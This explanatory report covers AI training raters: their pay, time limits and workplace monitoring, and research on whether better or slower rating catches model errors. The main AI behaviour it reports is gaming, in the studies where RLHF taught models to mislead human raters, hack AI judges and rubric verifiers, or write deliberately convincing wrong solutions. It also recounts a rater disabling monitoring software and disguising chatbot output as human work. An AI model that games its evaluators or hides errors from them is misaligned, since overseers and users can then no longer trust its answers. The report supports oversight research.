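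A complaint contains one side's unproven claims. Interviews have a similar weakness, especially since raters who share a forum may repeat one another's stories. The job advertisements are therefore the strongest evidence that Outlier pays less for overtime, while the claim that some tasks expire unpaid rests on workers' accounts.

Some hourly jobs have a less strict version of the same rule. A Telus worker who reviews YouTube videos said that a video might last three hours but the system allows, and pays for, only five minutes. At $14 an hour, that is $1.17 per video. A reviewer who takes ten minutes earns $7 an hour, so the hourly wage works like a piece rate.

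Expiry penalises slow work more harshly than a reduced rate does. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour for the first 60 minutes and half that rate for the next 30, then expires. A rater who submits after 90 minutes earns $37.50, but one who is still checking a minute later earns nothing. A rater with a doubtful claim left at minute 85 therefore has a strong incentive to submit a verdict without checking the claim. An organiser can avoid this by paying for all time worked up to the limit and accepting unfinished items.

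### Longer tasks and higher pay for specialists

Specialists have more time and much higher advertised pay. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (November 2025) described bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earning hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases. By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

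Those are eye-catching examples from a very uneven market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from the platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 the median rate for work in the same field could differ as much as tenfold between platforms:

| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | One-hour judgments for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
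| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 2,800 to 13,500 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 3,500 to 25,000 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 2,800 to 27,800 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 4,500 to 16,700 |

Part of the gap comes from where the platforms hire, but pay still ranged from $24 to $300 among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined. The job titles don't show whether the lower-paid lawyers would catch fewer errors, so an organiser has little reason to hire at either end of the range before testing people from both.

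Advertised rates also overstate earnings, because raters often work unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch describes a British man who trained models for Outlier at $15 an hour. He spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. At the same ratio, $150 an hour would become $112.50. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, which covered many generalists, the median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

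A specialist's task may take several hours, partly because specialists often write grading rubrics, ideal answers and "stumpers" (requests designed to make a model fail) as well as judging answers. On one Mercor project described by 凤凰网, the limit for a task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. A retail specialist who was trying to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards responded to the shorter limits by switching off the monitoring software and asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make the request harder. She then had another chatbot disguise the result as human writing, so the client was paying for human expertise but getting some model output.

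Companies can also cut the time available for each part of a task by adding work without raising the limit. Katya, the former journalist who rated chatbot conversations, later joined a project much like her first one, but she had to stump the model as well as write the rubric in the same number of hours, for $8 an hour less. Adding a requirement to a rubric or form also leaves less time for everything else if the limit stays the same.

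Mercor uses software called Insightful to record working time to the second. The software shows a prompt when someone has not typed for several minutes, and the company may deduct time that it classes as unproductive. Mercor says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating with AI. Both aims are legitimate, but typing is a bad measure of whether a rater is checking anything, because a lawyer can spend ten minutes reading a judgment to see whether it supports a citation without typing at all.

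On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Outlier's monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November.

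High pay doesn't bring stability either. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Mimi, a screenwriter in 凤凰网's feature, heard for five weeks that a paused project was about to resume. It resumed with more requirements and shorter expected times. No study has measured how such interruptions affect error detection, but raters who start a new project every two weeks spend a large share of their time learning instructions, and a time limit based on experienced raters' speed will be too short for these newcomers.

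### Ten to fifteen minutes per comparison

Some projects allow more time. Zoia Butenko, a researcher at the University of Oslo, led one for the data company Toloka with annotators from Mindrift, and describes it in *Modeling human preference*, a post on Toloka's site. The annotators compared pairs of answers from five language models on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They wrote two or three sentences to justify their choice on each criterion, and for truthfulness they had to check the models' claims and give sources. They could also answer "both are good", "both are bad" or "I don't know".

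A comparison took 10 to 15 minutes on average. Annotators were told to skip any that would take more than 30 minutes or required university-level knowledge of a field. They could do at most 30 a day, which would take 5 to 7.5 hours at the average pace. Butenko's team introduced this cap because some people were completing far more tasks than others and their preferences would have dominated the data, not because of concerns about fatigue.

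The 10 to 15 minutes had to cover reading, checking and up to five written justifications, so annotators had to work fairly quickly on long answers. The project could afford this much time partly because it was small. It collected preferences for 1,242 pairs, which would take 207 to 311 hours with one annotator per pair and cost at most about $6,200 at $20 an hour. Using the same procedure for 100,000 pairs would cost $333,000 to $500,000 at that wage.

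The skip rule kept the average time down by removing the hardest comparisons. That is sensible for a dataset about general preferences, but in medicine or law, specialists would have to rate the skipped items.

Butenko reports no miss rate for the project, and no public data links any of these time budgets, from Bard's three minutes to Mercor's eight hours, to a measured miss rate. Contractors could probably calculate miss rates for different time limits from data they already collect, since they time raters closely and score some of them on quality-control tasks. A client can require in the contract that the contractor report those scores together with the time limit in force, the share of tasks that expired and any change to the limit during the project.

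## Whether better or slower rating closes the gap

A miss rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next, because training changes which errors the model makes. A model trained on raters' approval may stop making the mistakes they catch but keep making the ones they miss. Hiring specialists or doubling the time raters get might therefore let fewer errors through at first, but the remaining errors might later be harder to spot. Several experiments test parts of this argument, mostly with AI judges in place of people. No published study appears to have trained the same model on the verdicts of human raters with different skills or time limits.

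### The threshold argument in numbers

The argument has three steps:

1. Training makes a model produce more of whatever passes the rater, whether or not it is correct.
2. A better or less hurried rater rejects more flawed answers.
3. The flawed answers that survive training are therefore mostly ones that the better rater also misses.

The exploitation threshold is how well hidden an error must be to usually get past the current raters. Better rating raises this threshold, but according to the argument, training then moves the model's errors above the new threshold too.

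The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. An error is hidden if a careful person who checks the obvious claims will usually still miss it. Most knowledge errors are hidden from crowdworkers, and some are hard for specialists to catch too, as GPQA and First Proof suggest. In this example, the untrained model makes equal numbers of visible, checkable and hidden errors. One round of training then makes each kind more or less common in proportion to how often raters let it pass.

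| Raters | Visible, checkable and hidden errors caught | Errors passed before training | After one round | When only hidden errors remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick crowdworkers | 90%, 40%, 5% | 55% | 77% | 95% |
| Crowdworkers with time to check | 95%, 80%, 10% | 38% | 74% | 90% |
| Specialists | 99%, 85%, 30% | 29% | 60% | 70% |

Specialists do best in every column, but they still miss 70% of the fully trained model's errors, which is more than the 55% of the untrained model's errors that quick crowdworkers miss. Extra time helps crowdworkers a lot before the model is trained, but very little once only hidden errors are left.

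A higher miss rate doesn't always mean that more errors get through. Suppose the untrained model gives 300 flawed answers in 1,000, with 100 visible, 100 checkable and 100 hidden errors, and quick crowdworkers approve 165 of the flawed answers. If training corrects the visible and checkable errors, 100 flawed answers remain and the crowdworkers approve 95. If training instead replaces those errors with hidden ones, 300 flawed answers remain and the crowdworkers approve 285. The miss rate rises from 55% to 95% in both cases, so an organiser needs to know whether the model has become more accurate as well as whether its errors have become harder to catch.

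*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of step 1 for an idealised setting. If an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, a sufficiently capable model ends up reporting what the evaluator would conclude instead of what is true. Some risk of this remains even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, if it would make mistakes in other situations.

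Real training does not always exploit flaws in a check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable checks, describes programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. The tests inflated the reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the model did not produce more of the wrong programs over 800 training steps. A mistake in the check that the model can't exploit for reward affects training much like random noise.

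Whether training makes a model better or worse can also depend on what share of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, simulated training with an automatic checker that accepted every correct answer and some wrong ones. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, training made the model more accurate. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These results come from one simulation, but they suggest that better rating early on could determine whether training improves the model, as well as removing some errors.

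### What raters missed in three and ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the main study with human raters. People judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The gold labels for the first task came from readers without a time limit, and those for the second came from running an average of 34 tests on each program.

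The raters were better prepared than those on many commercial projects. Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task, gave each a trial of ten items, and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept 10. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. They could also run the programs on their own tests.

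| Task and source of the training reward | Time limit | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the increase. The raters didn't put in less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

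Three minutes was far too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 238 words a minute, reading one takes about 16 minutes, so a rater could read only about a fifth of it, even with no time spent on the question or the model's argument. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. A rater with enough time to look for the figures in the passage might well have caught the error.

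Time limits had less to do with the programmers' difficulty. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that raters wrote. One passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. Another ten minutes of simple tests would probably not have helped much, but someone who knew which unusual inputs to try could have caught the error sooner.

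The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Training had made the errors harder to see, as the threshold argument predicts, at least for people who rely on tests to check programs.

### Why the study can't settle the question

One of the reward models for the reading task was trained on people's judgments of arguments, made without a time limit. The miss rate still rose by 24 points, but it is unclear what this shows about slow rating, because the increase could just as easily have come from faults in the reward model as from faults in those judgments.

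In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether the argument was true. The language model received only the beginning of each passage during training, and in about 86–88% of cases the missing part contained information needed to find the answer. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead.

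Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore also have made a difference.

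The replication left out the human study, so it did not directly measure the miss rate. It is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy flat on this task. But a model with 72% accuracy is still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody knows whether raters would find those errors easier or harder to catch than the ones it made before training.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs short is common, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. On that reading, the study tests an extremely short time budget, in which the reward is set without anyone consulting the source. It can't show what would happen if raters had 16 minutes or an hour.

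The programming result is more reliable. Between 30% and 35% of the problems were cut short in training, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Here too, the reward came from two tests rather than a human verdict, so a better rater would not have changed the training.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the miss rate increased much less than under the other rewards. Part of the difference on the reading task arose because the model got no reward for its arguments, so they stayed unconvincing and raters often answered "unsure", which the study counted as a rejection. Still, the comparison shows that training does not by itself make errors harder to catch, and that the effect depends on the reward.

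Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' ability, which they list as a limitation, so the study can't show how much of the increase specialists would have prevented.

### Training against judges of different ability

Experiments with AI judges have varied the judge's ability directly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school-level maths problems, with rewards from a judge that read each solution without seeing the correct answer. Wang set every judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The ranges below cover the two trained models.

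| Judge's size | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training | Accuracy of the larger trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45–56% | 98–99% | 61% to 43% |
| 3 billion parameters | 27–36% | 78–86% | 61% to 59% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16–22% | 47–54% | 61% to 61% |

This resembles the invented example. After training, the best of these judges passed about as many wrong answers as the worst had before training. The best judge was still well worth using, because the model trained against it did not lose accuracy. But the model didn't gain any either, whereas the same procedure with correct answers as the reward raised accuracy by about 5 points.

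Size was a poor guide to how often judges from different families were fooled. After training, 37% of the wrong answers that one 7-billion-parameter judge had originally rejected got past it, compared with 85% for another judge of the same size. A pretest was more useful, since judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less afterwards. This is another reason to trust human raters' results on seeded errors over their job titles.

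These judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and Wang did not penalize the trained model for moving far from the starting model, so a model in an ordinary RLHF project would probably learn to exploit its raters more slowly. An individual rater's lapses are also harder to exploit than a fixed AI judge's blind spots, though this doesn't apply to mistakes that most raters share.

A better judge helps less if the model it judges is also better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained on the approval of judges that started out identical to them. The judge with 8 billion parameters was the strictest at first, passing 44% of wrong answers, but it passed 93% after one round. The share rose from 65% to 89% for the smaller judge and from 60% to 89% for the larger one. In the main test, the smallest judge rated 94% of answers correct when only 20% were. Specialists who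 can judge today's model well may therefore need help judging the next one.

Training a model on a judge's verdicts may do more harm than good if the judge's accuracy is below a certain level. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which judges with up to 81% accuracy made a model worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. These levels will vary with the task and the mix of answers. A modest improvement in rating could be much more valuable if it raises accuracy past that level than if it doesn't.

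The clearest evidence for using a better judge comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on written criteria that either a weak or a strong AI verifier checked. The weak verifier agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76–83% of criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92%. The researchers then counted how often all three panel models rejected the credit that the trained model had newly won on individual criteria.

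With the weak verifier, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend, so better checking kept the errors from increasing but did not remove them. On a separate set of health questions, the model trained with the weak verifier improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training.

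The better verifier could not make up for bad scoring criteria. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without them preferred the model from before training. The trained model covered more points but was less factually correct, relevant and concise. Specialists could produce the same result, however long they take, if their checklist has no item for accuracy.

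### Are the surviving errors really harder to see?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 35% it credited something the answer never said, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The categories are broad enough that the errors within them could still have become subtler.

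Some surviving errors are not subtle. One solution that fooled Wang's best judge correctly sets out the sum of 5, 8 and 28 but gets 31 instead of 41. Anyone who redid the sum would catch the error. It survived because this judge tended to accept fluent solutions.

A different judge can therefore be as useful as a better one. Wrong answers that had fooled Wang's weakest judge rarely fooled a judge from another family. Answers that had fooled the stronger judges fooled it somewhat more often, which supports step 3, though a few of those answers were correct and the scoring program had misread them. In the invented example, specialists miss 60% of errors after one round of training on their own approval, but they would miss 46% after one round of training on quick crowdworkers' approval, because the model would not yet have adapted to the specialists.

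The best evidence for step 3 with human raters comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One model learned to write convincing wrong solutions while another learned to detect them. Over successive rounds of training, the flaws became confined to smaller parts of the solution, and people with limited time found them harder to spot. But the researchers deliberately rewarded the first model for deception, so its errors should be worse than those from ordinary training.

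### Why the gap might still close

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If that stays true as models improve, specialists could keep rejecting bad answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves. This advantage is greatest when the rater knows where to look. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to judge research-level proofs in two ways. The area under the curve was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs (guessing gives 0.5) and 0.90 when it judged whether one specific suspected error was real and serious. Extra time to search a whole answer doesn't guarantee that a rater will find its flaws, as the 50-minute code reviews at OpenAI showed.

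Hidden errors may also take the model more effort to produce than correct answers. An invented court case that survives a lawyer's search has to fit real dates, judges and precedents, and finding a genuine case may be easier. Chandna and colleagues' replication is consistent with this, since learning to answer correctly was an effective way to earn approval once the model could read the passages. In the prover-verifier experiment, the deceptive model needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions as the verifier improved. Its attacks stopped working after the first round against verifiers with a relative size of one-hundredth, while verifiers at one-thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth.

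Training a model to write answers that are easy to check may be of limited help here, since it can make the model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for checking.

Raters can also get help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic model argued against each answer before a weaker AI judge evaluated it. Without the critic, the model being trained quickly learned to fool the judge. With the critic, the judge's performance held up, and the debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. Weakening the judge further made it easier to fool, but another round of debate compensated. A good list of objections might similarly make up for some of a human rater's missing expertise, although this experiment doesn't test that.

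Both sides may be right about different questions. Where the model can find the correct answer, stricter rating makes correctness the easier way to get approval. Where it can't, it can either admit ignorance or make a mistake that raters may or may not catch. Better rating then closes the gap only if admitting ignorance gets higher ratings on average than trying to hide a mistake.

### Unannounced specialist audits

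An organiser who can't afford to have specialists check every answer can have them audit a random sample of the answers that quick raters approved. The audits must add new information about whether those answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, without such information, a complete record of training can be identical whether every approved answer is right or some are wrong.

They also tested audits on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to rules. The automatic checker checked only the last two digits, which a misleading hint in the prompt made easy to copy. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When auditors examined all the accepted answers and training discouraged the errors they found, 97.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. But these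 audits were always right, and the checker never rejected a correct answer. Specialists who catch 30% of hidden errors would expose only 7.5% of them by auditing a quarter of the approvals.

The penalty for a caught error determines how many audits are needed. Suppose an error that passes earns the model 1, a caught error loses k, and an honest "I don't know" earns 0.5. Quick raters pass 95% of hidden errors, and auditors catch 30% of those they see. If auditors see a share a of the approved answers, an error survives both checks with probability

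P = 0.95 × (1 − 0.3a),

and its expected reward is P − k(1 − P). This falls to 0.5, so that bluffing no longer pays, when

P = (0.5 + k) / (1 + k).

Correct answers also receive a heavy penalty when raters or auditors reject them by mistake. The last column assumes that raters and auditors each reject 10% of the correct answers they see.

| Penalty k | Share of approved answers to audit | Expected reward for a sound answer |
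|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.34 |

If each audit takes half an hour at $150 an hour, auditing 70% of 10,000 approved answers costs about $525,000, and auditing 12% costs about $90,000. But at k = 5, which allows this saving, a sound answer earns only 0.34 on average, so the model would do better to answer "I don't know" even when it is certain of the answer. With 10% false alarms, penalties much above 3 discourage honest answers as well as bluffs.

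Most of those wrongful penalties come from quick raters, so the organiser could penalise only errors that an auditor confirms and give zero for an ordinary rejection. At k = 5, auditors would then have to check 26% of approved answers, at a cost of about $200,000, and a sound answer would earn 0.76. This seems a much better trade-off, and it also limits the damage from crowdworkers' false alarms, which were common in the hotel summaries.

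These shares make bluffing the worse choice only when the model is certain to be wrong, so a model with some chance of being right would still answer. Under the second rule, auditors would have to check about 38% of approved answers to make "I don't know" the better choice whenever the model is less than 50% sure.

False alarms also affect real training in ways that a simple average leaves out. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rejecting correct answers slows early learning and lowers the final result. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting English answers. Misses may still do more damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), harm grew 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when checkers accepted too much as when they rejected too much. An organiser who has to choose should therefore lean towards strictness, but measure how many correct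 answers are rejected as a result.

A more serious problem is that the 30% catch rate works in the calculation only if auditors have some chance of catching each hidden error. If they always catch three kinds of error in ten and never catch the other seven, audits will remove only those three, whatever the penalty. The threshold argument then applies to the auditors. Rotating specialists with different training would help, as would seeding errors of each kind to find which kinds no auditor catches.

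The model also must not be able to predict which answers will be audited. If specialists audit only medical answers, training can make the model careful about medicine and leave its legal answers unchanged. Sampling at random from every subject avoids this but requires recruiting specialists in each one.

### Filtering answers before an expert sees them

When most candidate answers are wrong and expert time is scarce, an AI checker can remove some of the bad ones first. Nie and colleagues call their method one-sided verification. It aims to reject as many flawed answers as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a set share of sound ones, such as 5%. One part of their system, OSVerify, divides a solution into pieces and proposes errors in each. The other part decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

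An expert reads every answer that this filter passes, so a flawed answer that gets through takes up expert time but isn't approved automatically. When crowdworkers decided which answers a specialist should see, an answer that nobody objected to was approved without a specialist reading it. The serious loss with this filter is a sound answer that it rejects, since no expert will read it.

If a share p of candidates is sound, the filter catches a share c of the flawed ones, and its false alarm rate is f, an expert must read on average

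1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

candidates for each sound one found. Suppose 5% are sound. Without a filter, the expert reads 20. On research-level proofs, with false alarms capped at 5%, one AI model judging each whole proof repeatedly caught 36% of the flawed ones. The same model in OSVerify caught 58%, or 62% after further training. These rates would reduce the reading to about 13.8, 9.4 and 8.5 candidates.

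The expert can spend the saved time reviewing more slowly. If the expert has 40 hours for each sound result, reviewing 20 candidates allows two hours each, while reviewing 9.4 allows more than four. Across three sets of mathematical problems, OSVerify reduced the number of flawed candidates needing review by an average of 46% compared with repeated whole-proof judgments, and by 57% after training. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same problems they used to measure the results, so the reduction in a new project would probably be somewhat smaller.

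How a checker searches can matter more than how capable it is. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a number theory manuscript that recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. An organiser could give human specialists the same advantage by assigning each a short section to search and having someone else judge their objections.

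A filter keeps its catch rate only while the model has not been trained against it. If developers reward answers for passing the filter, the model can learn to get past it, as the models in Wang's experiments did with their judges. The organiser should therefore keep the filter's verdicts out of training where possible, and have experts read everything it passes and a random sample of what it rejects.
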